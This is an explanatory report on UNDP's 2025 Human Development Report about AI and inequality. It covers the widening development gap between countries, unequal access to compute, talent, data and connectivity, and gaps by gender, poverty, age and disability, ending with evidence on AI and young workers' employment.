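# The UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report on AI and inequality between and within countries

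## What is the 2025 Human Development Report, and why does it expect AI to affect the gap between countries?

The Human Development Report is the flagship publication of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Since 1990 it has compared countries by how long people live, how much schooling they get and what they earn, and most editions also take up a theme. The 2025 edition, UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025, "the Report"), is about artificial intelligence. It came out on 6 May 2025, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). Much of it concerns inequality between rich and poor countries and between groups within them. UNDP's Asia-Pacific bureau published a separate report, *The Next Great Divergence*, in December 2025.

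Pedro Conceição, who directs UNDP's Human Development Report Office, was the lead author, with a research staff of eighteen. The office has editorial independence, and a disclaimer at the front of the Report separates its findings and recommendations from the official position of UNDP and of the member states on UNDP's board, so a claim's appearance in the Report does not mean that the UN believes it. An advisory board co-chaired by Laura Chinchilla, a former president of Costa Rica, and the economist Michael Spence advised the team. Chapter 1 uses a "ladder of generality" from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who sat on the advisory board. On this ladder, each new kind of machine handles more sorts of task with less human effort.

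The report has six chapters. Chapter 1 covers how AI differs from earlier digital technology, and chapter 2 covers how it affects human agency, meaning people's ability to set their own goals and act on them. Chapter 3 follows AI use from early childhood to old age. Chapter 4 discusses the stories people tell about AI and disability, care and gender. Chapter 5 covers who holds power over the technology, and chapter 6 covers policy. The argument about the gap between countries is mostly in chapters 1, 5 and 6.

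### A gap that had started to widen

Conceição's team measures that gap with the Human Development Index (HDI), a score from 0 to 1 that combines three parts:

- Health = (life expectancy − 20) / 65
- Education = the average of (expected years of schooling / 18) and (adults' mean years of schooling / 15)
- Income = (ln of income per person − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100), in dollars adjusted for price differences

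The HDI is the cube root of the product of its three parts, so a very low score in one part pulls down the whole index. The income part uses a logarithm, so each doubling of income adds the same amount to it, about 0.105, whether from $2,000 to $4,000 per person or from $20,000 to $40,000. UNDP sorts countries into four HDI groups: low (below 0.550), medium (0.550 to 0.699), high (0.700 to 0.799) and very high (0.800 and above).

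For decades, low-HDI countries had been catching up with very-high-HDI countries, but the gap widened again over the four years before the Report. The reversal is small. The chart's scale for the gap runs from 0.390 to 0.410 for 2016 to 2024, compared with 0.380 to 0.460 for the full series since 1992. It coincided with a slowdown in global HDI, which fell in 2020 and 2021, recovered, and then grew more slowly. The rise the Report projected for 2024 was the smallest on record outside the crisis years, at a little over a fifth of the usual yearly gain.

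On the pre-2020 trend, the world as a whole would have reached a very high HDI by about 2030. On the 2021–2024 trend, it would do so a few years later, and at the 2023–2024 pace, decades later. That last projection is weak support for a headline because it extrapolates a single year's change, itself partly an estimate, over decades.

The next year's figures supported it. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, published on 1 December 2026, puts the rise in global HDI in 2025 at 0.001, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020, and projects that the world will reach very high human development around 2060. Every developing region remains below its pre-2020 path, according to UNDP's press release, *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*. The projected shortfall is nearly 2.5 times as large in the least developed countries as in the mostly rich members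 of the OECD.

This comparison differs somewhat from the older one between low and very high HDI countries, which has become harder to track over time. China's HDI reached 0.813 in 2025, moving it into the very high group (Shen 2026, *China enters very high human development group*). Adding 1.4 billion people just above the threshold lowers that group's average, so the measured gap shrinks even if nothing changes in poor countries. Tracking the gap consistently now requires keeping the same countries in each group.

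None of this is evidence that AI widened the gap between countries. The gap began to widen around the pandemic, before ChatGPT brought generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) to a mass public at the end of 2022. In 2026, UNDP stressed other causes: conflict, food insecurity and a more volatile climate. The Report treats the widening gap as the background to AI's arrival.

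### From factories to AI

The argument about AI starts with manufacturing for export, which over the past two or three decades created jobs in large numbers and cut poverty in poor countries. Conceição's team sees a "triple squeeze" on this route to growth: poor countries get too little finance from abroad, factories offer fewer jobs, partly because of automation, and trade tensions limit exports. The shortage of finance has since worsened. UNDP's administrator, Alexander De Croo, said that aid to poor countries had fallen by nearly a third in two years, as Shalal (2026) reported in *UN report shows historic low in progress on human development*.

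Automation hurts poor countries even when it happens elsewhere. A firm in a rich country that can automate has less reason to move production to where wages are low. To compete in global supply chains, a factory in a poor country has to buy much the same machinery, so it hires few people. The economist Dani Rodrik calls this jobless industrialization. In many low HDI countries, workers now move from farming into services without first working in factories. However, Kruse and others (2023), cited in the Report's endnotes, found manufacturing growing in some low- and middle-income countries, although they too expected automation to limit further jobs.

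Whether AI makes this worse depends on the kind of AI that firms adopt. The economist Daron Acemoğlu uses the term "so-so" for technology that replaces workers while raising productivity very little. A large productivity gain can bring jobs back. An endnote gives the example of jet engines, which made each pilot far more productive. Fares fell, people flew more, and airlines ended up needing more pilots. So-so AI saves employers a little on wages but hardly lowers prices, so demand doesn't grow enough to bring the lost jobs back. A poor country that adopts it loses some of its remaining routes into paid work and gets little growth in return.

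The hopeful argument is that generative AI might ease poor countries' shortage of experts such as doctors and engineers, who take years to train. Earlier computers made that shortage a greater disadvantage by taking over routine work, which raised the relative value of work that needs judgement. With generative AI, anyone who can describe a problem in ordinary language can draw on knowledge that used to require a specialist. The Report's examples include AI tools that help community health workers screen for breast cancer and voice bots that support women's healthcare in Bangladesh.

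The best evidence for this comes from workplaces. AI improved the performance of newly hired call centre workers more than that of experienced ones, and researchers found similar patterns in writing, software development and management consultancy. So AI can narrow the gap between novices and experts in the same firm. Applying this finding to countries is speculative, because new call centre workers already have a computer, an internet connection and a supervisor, which people in poorer countries may lack.

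Radiology is the Report's main example of AI working alongside people. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists unnecessary within a decade. Demand for them has grown instead, and there was a worldwide shortage when Conceição's team was writing. The team argues that this happened because reading scans is only one of a radiologist's many tasks, someone has to interpret the AI's recommendations, and radiologists spend the time saved on other work. This is reasonable evidence that automating a task need not eliminate a job. It is weaker evidence for poor countries, because radiologists are scarce and highly trained, unlike the workers whose jobs are at risk in the triple squeeze.

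The 2025 Human Development Report uses the term "complementarity economy" for an economy arranged so that AI and people work together instead of competing. Automation still happens in it, but policy favours augmentation, meaning AI that helps people do more or creates new work for them. It is hard to say how far policy can shift economies towards augmentation. The report sorts jobs by their exposure to AI, using a method from Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023). In all four HDI groups, more jobs looked open to augmentation than to automation, but the largest share of exposed jobs fell into a category labelled "a big unknown", which could be either augmented or automated.

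The 2025 Human Development Report argues that AI's effect on the gap between countries depends on who has access to it and how they use it. It does not forecast whether the gap will widen or close. Using AI requires electricity and an internet connection, and countries that also want to build it need compute, skilled people and data. A second divide separates societies that use AI to complement what people do from those that use it as a substitute. According to the Report, poor choices about how to use AI risk disappointment soon and perhaps wider economic divergence over the coming decades.

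This argument is hard to disprove because any change in the gap can be attributed to how well countries chose. Researchers can test its separate steps, though, and the squeeze on manufacturing has firmer support than the idea that cheap access to expertise will make up for it.

### What people in 21 countries expected

The Report Office also ran a survey with UNDP's Chief Digital Office and the polling firm GeoPoll. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they asked 19 questions of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries. They mostly phoned randomly selected people, but respondents in Germany and the United States answered online. UNDP's *AI in the Eyes of the World* lists a sample of about 1,000 for each country, including large ones such as China and India and small ones such as Fiji and Comoros.

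The surveyed countries hold 63 percent of the world's population, but that share does not make the pooled sample representative of the world. Comoros, with under a million inhabitants, supplied about as many answers as India, so the pooled results depend on how the analysts weight each country. A telephone poll also misses people without phones, who have the least access to digital technology.

These are the main results, in percent of respondents. The first two rows are averages across education, health and work.

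| | Low and medium HDI | High HDI | Very high HDI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used AI in the past month | 14.4 | 23.6 | 19.0 |
| Expect to use AI within a year | 66.1 | 68.9 | 45.9 |
| Expect AI to replace or significantly change their job | 56.9 | 57.5 | 40.0 |
| Expect AI to help them find new kinds of job | 63.8 | 68.6 | 51.6 |
| Expect AI to raise their productivity at work | 69.5 | 69.7 | 54.0 |

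Reported AI use was highest in the high HDI group, which then included China, Brazil and Indonesia (Tech Brew, 2025). The Report's text puts use at about 20 percent at all HDI levels, which overstates the 14.4 percent in the poorest group. The groups ranked differently on expectations, with people in very high HDI countries expecting less of every effect, good or bad.

The first column merges low and medium HDI countries, so Pakistan (low) and India (medium) share one figure. This is the most awkward feature for a study of inequality, because Conceição's team is worried about the gap between the low and very high groups, and the published figures give no separate result for the low group. If people in the poorest countries use AI far less than Indians do, the difference won't be visible in the merged figure.

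The rise from 14.4 to 66.1 percent is also partly due to differences between the questions. For past use, interviewers asked whether people had interacted with AI in the last 30 days through learning apps, healthcare services or work software. For future use, they asked how likely people were to use an AI tool over the next 12 months for training, medical advice or work tasks. The second period is about twelve times as long, and the activities differ. For example, asking a chatbot for medical advice is different from using a health service that includes AI. People may also say they are likely to use AI and then not do so. The gap between the two figures is therefore a poor measure of how fast use will grow, though the team presents it as an "expected increase in use".

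The figures in the last three rows combine everyone who answered "likely" or "very likely" with half of those who answered "neutral". If 60 percent of a group agree and 20 percent are neutral, the published figure is 70. Splitting the neutral answers evenly is a defensible convention, but the Report then says that 70 percent of respondents in low and medium HDI countries "expect" AI to make them more productive, even though that figure includes some who answered "neutral". Elsewhere in the Report, a chart on the same productivity question counts only the "likely" and "very likely" answers.

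The ranking of the groups probably still holds. Low and medium HDI countries lead very high HDI countries by 15.5 points on productivity, and the neutral rule alone could produce that lead only if their share of neutral answers were 31 points higher. The levels are less reliable, but readers can recalculate them without the neutral answers, using the questionnaire and data file on the survey's download page, UNDP's *Explore and download survey data* (2025).

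## How unequal is countries' access to compute, talent, data and connectivity?

Poor countries are short of the compute, skilled people and data needed to build AI, and often of the electricity and internet connections needed to use it. These shortages have different causes, and researchers have measured some of them far better than others.

The UNDP's 2025 report divides the AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, large general-purpose models, and applications. A few American firms lead in several of them. Nvidia had 92 percent of the revenue from graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) for data centres in 2023. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 67 percent of cloud revenue in the first quarter of 2024. These are companies' market shares, and customers in most countries can buy from these companies. The shares are still relevant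 to inequality between countries because they are evidence of how hard it is for anyone else to enter these markets, and because the chips are subject to the laws of the countries where they are located.

### Compute

Designing an advanced chip and equipping a factory to make it costs an enormous amount, but each additional chip costs little. The largest producers therefore have the lowest average costs, which newcomers struggle to match. One company, ASML, effectively controls the supply of the most important chip-making equipment.

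Demand for compute has also grown very fast. According to the Report, the compute used to train notable models has risen by a factor of 4.7 a year since 2010, and this increase accounts for 60 to 95 percent of recent performance gains. At that rate, a cluster big enough to train a leading model one year has about a fifth of the compute needed the next. A country that buys one national supercomputer and then stops investing would stay near the frontier only briefly.

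As of March 2024 the United States hosted about half the world's data centres, but this count gives a small server facility the same weight as a giant campus. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) instead measures the electrical capacity of AI-oriented sites. The United States had 67 percent of that capacity in 2024, or 9.2 of 13.8 gigawatts. Companies used to spread data centres out to be near their users, but the newer AI sites form clusters. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) found that North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific host over 90 percent of leading firms' projected AI compute.

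Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but under 1 percent of its data-centre capacity, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026). *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts more than 140 data centres on the continent, including 64 in South Africa, 28 in Nigeria and 19 in Kenya, and attributes this uneven distribution in large part to reliable electricity. Pakistan's total data-centre capacity is 20 megawatts, according to UNDP's chief digital officer, Robert Opp, in *AI for Development*, while a single site planned in Texas is designed for 1,400 megawatts.

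The Report acknowledges that cloud computing lets people use chips located in other countries. A researcher in Lagos, for example, can rent a GPU in Virginia. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing taxes on AI use, borrows the terms "Compute North" for countries that host advanced chips and "Compute South" for countries that must rent them. The hosts still have an advantage, because they get priority access and can regulate or tax the hardware.

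The Report's most quoted figure on unequal access is that only 5 percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute for complex AI tasks. Opp repeats it, citing a 2024 UNDP blog post. The figure is plausible but weakly sourced, and it depends heavily on who counts as AI talent and which tasks count as complex.

The cost of keeping up has risen since the Report came out. The company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) add up to as much as about $740 billion of capital spending planned by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2026, a large part of it for data centres. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that the projected spending of the big American data-centre operators exceeds the GDP of many countries. The UNDP Report's own investment figure, $70.2 billion flowing to the United States in 2024, measures something other than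 companies' capital spending, so comparing it with the $740 billion can't show how fast spending grew.

### Talent

Skilled people tend to go where the pay and the compute are. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022. Universities and governments struggle to match what companies offer, and the companies that offer the most are mostly in rich countries, so they also attract skilled people from abroad.

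According to the Report, the United States attracts 60 percent of elite AI researchers (roughly the top 2 percent). India now keeps 20 percent of its AI researchers, up from almost none in 2019, and China keeps 47 percent, up from 29 percent. The Report's figures for China are doubtful. The think tank MacroPolo published the same two numbers in its *Global AI Talent Tracker* as the share of the world's top-tier AI researchers who took their first degree in China, which measures where researchers come from rather than how many stay.

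The 2025 Human Development Report also uses LinkedIn data to argue that high-income countries gained AI talent in 2023 while low- and middle-income countries lost it. Its chart shows net migration of members who list AI skills, per 10,000 LinkedIn members, for 49 economies. India has the largest net loss, which is decent evidence that it loses skilled people to richer countries, but two high-income countries, Israel and the Republic of Korea, also had net losses. The report describes a "widening chasm" between 2019 and 2023, which a chart of one year cannot show. None of the 49 economies is low-income and only one, South Africa, is in Africa, so the chart provides no evidence about countries such as Chad or Malawi.

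India also comes first on a second LinkedIn measure, which compares how often people in the same set of occupations list AI skills in different countries. India could lead on this measure even if people in those occupations were a small part of its workforce.

### What the readiness rankings leave out

Several organisations rank countries by how prepared they are for AI. The Report summarises four of these rankings in a table, and they show much the same gap as the LinkedIn data.

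Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool covers 36 countries. India is the only lower-middle-income country among them, and it ranks fourth. The table describes this as "showing low AI vibrancy in lower-income countries", which is a strange reading because India ranks near the top and Stanford gave most poor countries no score rather than a low one.

The Global AI Index, from the media company Tortoise, is broader, covering 83 countries. Its top ten includes India and China, although the table describes India as the only low- or middle-income country in that group. The World Bank classes China as upper-middle-income.

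Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index is more useful for poor countries. Its technology score shows large gaps in Sub-Saharan Africa and in Latin America and the Caribbean. The 2024 edition found low- and middle-income countries improving on governance, ethics and data strategy, and Conceição's team suggests that this might be closing gaps. But writing a data strategy costs a government a tiny fraction of what a data centre does, so strategy scores would probably rise first, whether or not other improvements follow.

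### Data and language

Social media and search companies have spent years accumulating data that nobody else has, because each new user makes a platform more attractive to the next. AI may add another feedback loop, in which developers use data from a model's users to improve it, and the improved model attracts more users. The Report makes fairly cautious claims about how strong this effect is. Private data should become more valuable anyway as developers run out of public text, although one analysis the Report cites found that using data from private platforms, messages and email would delay a shortage by only about 18 months.

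People in poor countries contribute little to these stores because many are offline and many speak languages with little digital text. According to the Report, around 90 percent of generative AI's training material is in English. Its sources for this all date from 2023, so the figure describes an early generation of models and may be too high for current ones. But the World Bank still finds that a few languages dominate training data. Opp counts 1.2 billion native speakers of "low-resource" languages, meaning those with little data to train on, for whom many models work badly or don't exist.

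The skew is cultural as well as linguistic. Atari and others (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers to questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs and values, with those of people in 65 countries. In the Report's chart of their results, ChatGPT's answers correlate most closely with those of people in very high HDI countries and least with those of people in low HDI countries.

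This finding may partly reflect countries' cultural closeness to the United States, where OpenAI developed ChatGPT, rather than HDI itself. The Report acknowledges that researchers can't attribute the skew to English training text alone, and the studies it cites on other languages conflict. The practical harm also depends on the question. American views about the family in a model's output matter little to a farmer asking how to treat a maize disease, but someone asking how to settle an inheritance dispute could get advice that makes no sense where they live.

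Small groups can work on the language gap without waiting for large companies. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, built an app that lets speakers upload recordings. It uses the recordings to train chatbots and language-learning tools under the community's own rules for its data.

### Electricity and the internet

The best evidence on the poorest countries is about connectivity, which is severely lacking there. In a spotlight written for the Report, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) estimates that mobile broadband reached 96 percent of the world's population in 2024, while 32 percent of people did not use the internet. About 28 percent of people were therefore offline despite living within range of a signal, so coverage is not the obstacle for most people who are offline.

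Price is one reason connectivity is unequal. People in Sub-Saharan Africa's low-income countries spend about 5 percent of their income on an entry-level mobile data plan, 14 times the share Europeans spend. The average subscription in low-income economies carries 2 gigabytes a month, which a subscriber in a high-income country uses in under four days. Two gigabytes is plenty for typing questions to a chatbot but not for much video or image use, and downloading even a small AI model could take up most of it.

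Almost 30 percent of people in the rural parts of low-income countries still have no internet coverage. Across low-income countries as a whole, 27 percent of people are online, compared with 67 percent worldwide, according to ITU figures in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026).

All of this depends on electricity. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* reports that almost 600 million people in Africa have none. Even a connection to the grid doesn't guarantee a supply. For example, only a quarter of Nigeria's installed generating capacity is available. Nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, according to *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the World Bank's press release for its 2026 report.

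In low HDI countries, fewer than one student in 20 has basic skills in mathematics and science, the Report estimates at the end of its sixth chapter. In the Asia-Pacific, fewer than 20 percent of rural residents can do basic digital tasks, according to an article about *The Next Great Divergence*, a separate report from UNDP's regional bureau. The ITU treats skills as one of six parts of useful connectivity, along with quality, availability, affordability, security and devices, and says that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another.

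### How the shortages feed one another

Companies avoid building large data centres where the power keeps failing. Engineers who want to train models then have a reason to leave, and fewer people remain to collect local speech and text or build products with them. As a result, AI tools work poorly in the local language and fewer people use them. That leaves less data for the next version and less revenue to justify better networks.

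Conceição's team similarly argues that lower-income countries train talent and then lose it because they lack compute, data and institutional support. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* describes how poor connectivity leads to missing data, which in turn leads to models that under-represent local languages and values. The chart at the end of chapter 6 adds some rough support. Low HDI countries tend to combine low scores on students' skills, government readiness for AI and economic complexity, a measure of how varied and sophisticated a country's exports are.

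That chart shows that the weaknesses occur together, but not how strongly each one causes the next, and nobody cited here has estimated that. There is also some evidence that a country can make progress on one weakness while the others remain. If the Report's figures are right, India went from keeping almost none of its AI researchers to keeping a fifth of them within a few years, while its internet access and electricity supply were still well short of a rich country's.

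### Using AI takes far less than building it

Most of the gaps described so far concern building AI. A developer pays once to train a model and can then serve people anywhere at a small cost per question. A country can therefore use AI heavily without owning any advanced chips.

The World Bank bases its advice on this distinction. Its 2026 report recommends that developing countries first adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local conditions, and only later try to advance the frontier, which most don't need to do. It favours "small AI", cheap applications designed for the phones and connections people already have. In Kenya, for example, researchers deployed a chatbot in 2023 that advised maize farmers over WhatsApp on matters government advisers used to cover during occasional visits.

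The Report also makes a case for small language models, some of which can run on a device without an internet connection. It gives the example of InkubaLM, a model built for African languages, which it rates as good as larger models at tasks such as translation and judging the sentiment of a text. But these tasks are narrow, and a small model that does them well is no substitute for a frontier model that can write software or work through a difficult diagnosis.

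Open-weight models narrow that difference a good deal. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in December 2026. A company in Dhaka can download such a model, adapt it to Bengali and keep using it whatever its developer later decides. This makes the company less dependent on a supplier but leaves most of the compute problem unsolved, since the largest open models need far more computing power than a laptop has and the company must still own or rent the servers. The benefit may also be temporary. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

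Data on use don't show a simple split between rich and poor countries. When ChatGPT launched at the end of 2022, more than 90 percent of its web traffic came from high-income countries, but by mid-2023 most came from middle-income ones. By March 2024, India, Brazil, the Philippines and Indonesia were four of the top five countries for traffic. According to the World Bank, ChatGPT took five months after reaching 3 percent of people in rich countries to reach the same share in developing ones, while the internet took six years.

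These figures somewhat understate the inequality because they don't account for population. Middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people and high-income countries about a sixth. If each group supplies half the traffic, high-income countries have roughly four times as many visits per person. The 3 percent threshold is also low.

UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and that nearly 70 percent of them live in developing countries. Yet two in three people use AI tools in some high-income economies, compared with close to 5 percent in many low-income countries. Developing countries can still have most of the users because they have most of the world's people, and the large middle-income ones supply most of their users. The comparison of rates sets leading rich countries against typical poor ones, so the gap looks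 wider than it would between typical countries in each group. Even so, a rate as low as 5 percent suggests that use in the poorest countries is well below the Report's combined survey figure for low and medium HDI countries.

The World Bank finds that business adoption of AI in developing countries has risen sharply to match the American rate, but also that developing countries still lag, with wider gaps for more complex uses and between small and large firms. The most likely explanation is that firms everywhere have adopted simple uses, such as drafting and translating text, while uses that require good data, trained staff and changes to how a business runs have spread much less. On its page for the report, the World Bank also warns that importing AI tools is not enough.

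Unequal access matters because the kinds of jobs people do explain little of the gap in what AI could offer them. The World Bank estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing economies and 18.7 percent in high-income countries. But if exposure to AI and adoption stay at current levels, the Bank expects AI to affect productivity much less in developing economies than in advanced ones.

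## Who is left behind within countries?

Women, older people, people with disabilities and people with little money or schooling tend to use digital technology less than others in the same country. UNDP's 2025 report covers gender in the most detail, arguing mainly that counting who has a phone or a connection gives an incomplete picture, because gaps in skills and use have persisted despite many programmes to widen women's access. The report attributes these gaps to social norms, especially the expectation that women do most of the unpaid care and housework.

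### From unpaid care to jobs in AI

Care work takes time that people could spend learning digital skills. In household surveys cited in the Report, women's average score on an index of these skills falls from 0.144 among those with no children to 0.028 among those with four. This fall alone is weak evidence that care work is the cause, because women with large families are often poorer and left school earlier. Comparing women with men is more useful, since fathers of large families also tend to be poor. Women without children score slightly higher than men without children, but among parents with the same number of children, men score higher, and the gap is larger with two or three children than with one. However, the gap never exceeds 0.029, and the sample of men is small.

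Norms also affect what girls study. Across 80 countries, boys are more likely to want careers in science and engineering, while girls more often want to work with people. Where people don't think of these subjects as male, girls do as well as boys or better. Women are 35 percent of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, a share that has hardly changed since 2010–2011. The share varies a lot between countries, which is hard to explain by a fixed difference in ability.

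Women are about a third of scientific researchers but only 12 percent of AI researchers. They make up 30 percent of AI talent, which is presumably a broader group. Women who work in data and AI have more formal education than their male colleagues but hold more of the low-status, low-paid jobs. Differences in skill don't seem to explain this. A comparison of code from 1,728 open-source projects found that women and men organised their files differently but wrote code of similar quality.

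There is some evidence for each link in this chain, but it comes from different groups of people. The household surveys mostly cover poorer countries, while most AI researchers work in richer ones. These figures can't show how much of women's absence from AI research comes from unpaid care rather than other causes, such as discrimination in hiring.

By one estimate, domestic automation could free up 9.3 percent of women's time for paid work in Japan and 5.8 percent in the United Kingdom. Conceição's team is sceptical because, although earlier household appliances saved women time and helped many take jobs, people also came to expect cleaner homes and women kept doing most of the housework.

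### How women's use of AI compares with men's

In UNDP's survey, 37 percent of women and 41 percent of men were AI users. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, these rates would make women about 47 percent of users. The Report also cites web-traffic data with a much larger gap, in which women are only 33 percent of ChatGPT's users. The difference probably depends on what counts as use, since the survey's broad questions also covered services such as streaming, while the traffic data cover one chatbot. Each figure is for a single point in time, so neither can show whether the gap is closing.

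Men also use AI for work more than women do at every level of schooling. According to the chart's heading, this holds in all HDI groups, but the chart pools the 21 countries and so can't show that. Its note also doesn't mention limiting the data to people with jobs, so part of the gap could arise because women are less likely to be employed in many countries.

Research cited in the Report found that gender gaps in the use of generative AI persist even when people get better access to it, so access can't fully explain them. Women also report more concern than men about privacy and trust when they use generative AI.

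Women's lower use of AI matters more because AI seems to have more scope to help in their jobs. According to the Report, a larger share of women's jobs than of men's is exposed to augmentation. But exposure is an estimate of what AI could do with the tasks in a job, not of whether anyone uses it. A bookkeeper in a highly exposed job may have no AI tool, or she may use one and her employer may expect more work for the same pay.

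Exposure to AI can also mean a greater risk of losing out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of American payrolls, found that women's jobs were more exposed on average and that employment of young people in highly exposed jobs had fallen.

### Abuse and biased models

Gender-based abuse online drives women off platforms where they might otherwise find work or take part in politics. The Report cites surveys in which 38 percent of women had experienced gender-based violence online, which covers harassment, threats and the sharing of sexual images without consent. The figure was 58 percent among young women in 31 countries and 73 percent among women journalists.

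Most of these surveys date from 2020 and 2021, before generative AI was widely available, so they can't show how much it has added to the abuse. The evidence on deepfakes, fake images or videos made with AI, is more direct. Pornography makes up 98 percent of deepfake videos online, and 99 percent of the people it targets are women. Generative AI also lets one abuser write convincing messages in bulk or invent a damaging history for someone. A few projects use AI to counter abuse, such as SOFIA, a chatbot that helps women report attacks to social media platforms and assess whether they can go to the police.

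Bias is a less visible problem. Language models learn stereotypes from the human-written text they are trained on. When ChatGPT translated between English and languages such as Bengali and Malay, which have gender-neutral pronouns, it assigned genders to occupations based on stereotypes.

Developers have reduced the most obvious bias by training models on human feedback. GPT-4, for instance, overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people. But when researchers asked it to choose someone for a management workshop, it picked Ben over Julia. Some corrections have also overshot, and language models now put women in stories about various occupations more often than men, a 37 percent deviation from American employment data.

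Conceição's team argues that technical fixes alone can't settle such cases, because someone first has to decide what would be fair. A story generator could match the actual share of women among engineers, or it could show equal numbers so that girls see more role models. Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness, some of which are mathematically incompatible. Four widely used tests of bias in language models lacked a definition of "stereotype".

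This is a good argument that technical fixes are insufficient, but they still matter. By the Report's own account, they removed much of the explicit bias. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the Ben and Julia result may not hold for current ones.

People can suffer from bias without choosing to use AI. Automated body scanners at airports raise more false alarms for Black passengers (particularly women), older people and people wearing turbans. A company that replaces its staff with an automated service can shut out customers who can't read or see the screen.

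### Schooling, poverty, age and disability

The Report's largest dataset on poverty covers nearly 8.1 million people in 94 countries. Among adults aged 19 to 64, 17.0 percent of those in poor households with little schooling have internet access, compared with 60.7 percent of those in households with neither disadvantage. A household counts as poor if its deprivations add up to at least a third of the weighted total, and as having little schooling if nobody in it has completed six years of school.

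These categories overlap because schooling and electricity are among the ten indicators of poverty. The data show how badly disadvantages combine, but they are less useful for working out whether money or schooling matters more. In UNDP's survey, people with more schooling also used AI more for work.

Some useful services need very little equipment. M-Shule, a Kenyan learning platform, uses AI to choose lessons and sends them by text message, so children can use it without the internet. It has reached more than 20,000 children, including some in the Dadaab refugee camp, and teaches in minority languages that the standard curriculum leaves out. But the Report gives no test results to show how much the children learned.

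The age divide is wide even in rich countries. In Canada, 99 percent of people aged 15 to 24 use the internet, compared with 72 percent of those aged 75 and older. In France and Japan, only around 50 percent of the older group use it. In UNDP's survey, 42 percent of students used AI tools more than once a week, compared with 22 percent of workers and 9 percent of retired people.

Part of this divide should shrink as people who grew up with the internet get older. But some of the divide will probably remain, because people use the internet less as they become frail or their memory declines. Older people may also get worse results from AI that others use on their behalf. Only about 26 percent of health-related AI models include age-specific data, and those that do have little on people over 85, although older people use healthcare the most.

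The Report finds that, on average across 46 mostly low- or middle-income countries, 28 percent of people with disabilities use the internet, compared with 39 percent of people without. Disability becomes more common with age, and older people are less likely to be online, so age probably accounts for some of this gap.

AI could help people with disabilities a great deal. It already captions speech for deaf people and describes images for blind people, who can't check whether the descriptions are right. Google's Relate app learns to recognise speech that strangers find hard to understand, but it works only in English and needs a fairly good smartphone. Its model was trained on American English and misses local expressions from elsewhere.

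Conceição's team connects such problems to where the technology comes from. Most patents for assistive technology, both conventional devices and those that use AI or robotics, are filed in China, the United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea and Europe. The two charts behind this claim are labelled 2000–2010, well before generative AI. They also count where companies filed for protection, which is often where they expect to sell, so they are better evidence of which markets companies cared about than of who invented the devices. Still, a company that designs for customers in Tokyo has little reason to test its product on a cheap phone in rural Malawi.

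### Do beginners gain most?

The Report's main reason for hoping that AI will narrow gaps at work is that new call centre workers gain more from it than experienced ones. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found this by measuring how many more cases agents resolved per hour once they had AI, with the agents sorted into five groups by skill and five by time in the job. The least skilled agents also gained the most, and the most experienced had no detectable gain.

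This study compares people in their first weeks on the job with its most experienced group, who have done the same job for at least 12 months. That gap in experience is much smaller than the one between a school leaver and a senior engineer, and everyone in the study already had a job. The Report acknowledges that nobody knows whether the finding lasts or extends to more complex occupations.

The report also cites evidence that companies investing more in AI end up with a larger share of junior staff, but more recent American data point the other way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and divided them into fifths. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by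 about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The drop in employment came mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where people use AI to complement their own work, which fits the Report's distinction between automation and augmentation.

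The two studies are compatible, because AI can make a new employee nearly as productive as an experienced one while giving the employer less reason to hire new employees. This may be happening in customer service itself. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, used the same payroll data to show that employment held steady or grew among older customer service representatives while it declined among young ones.

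It is less clear that AI caused the decline. In the payroll data, young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees halves this to 9 points. That could mean something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or that AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that degrees teach.

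The decline is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in a large government survey. The survey gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The payroll sample has more large companies and more exposed occupations than the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and the findings are best read as a warning about entry-level hiring.

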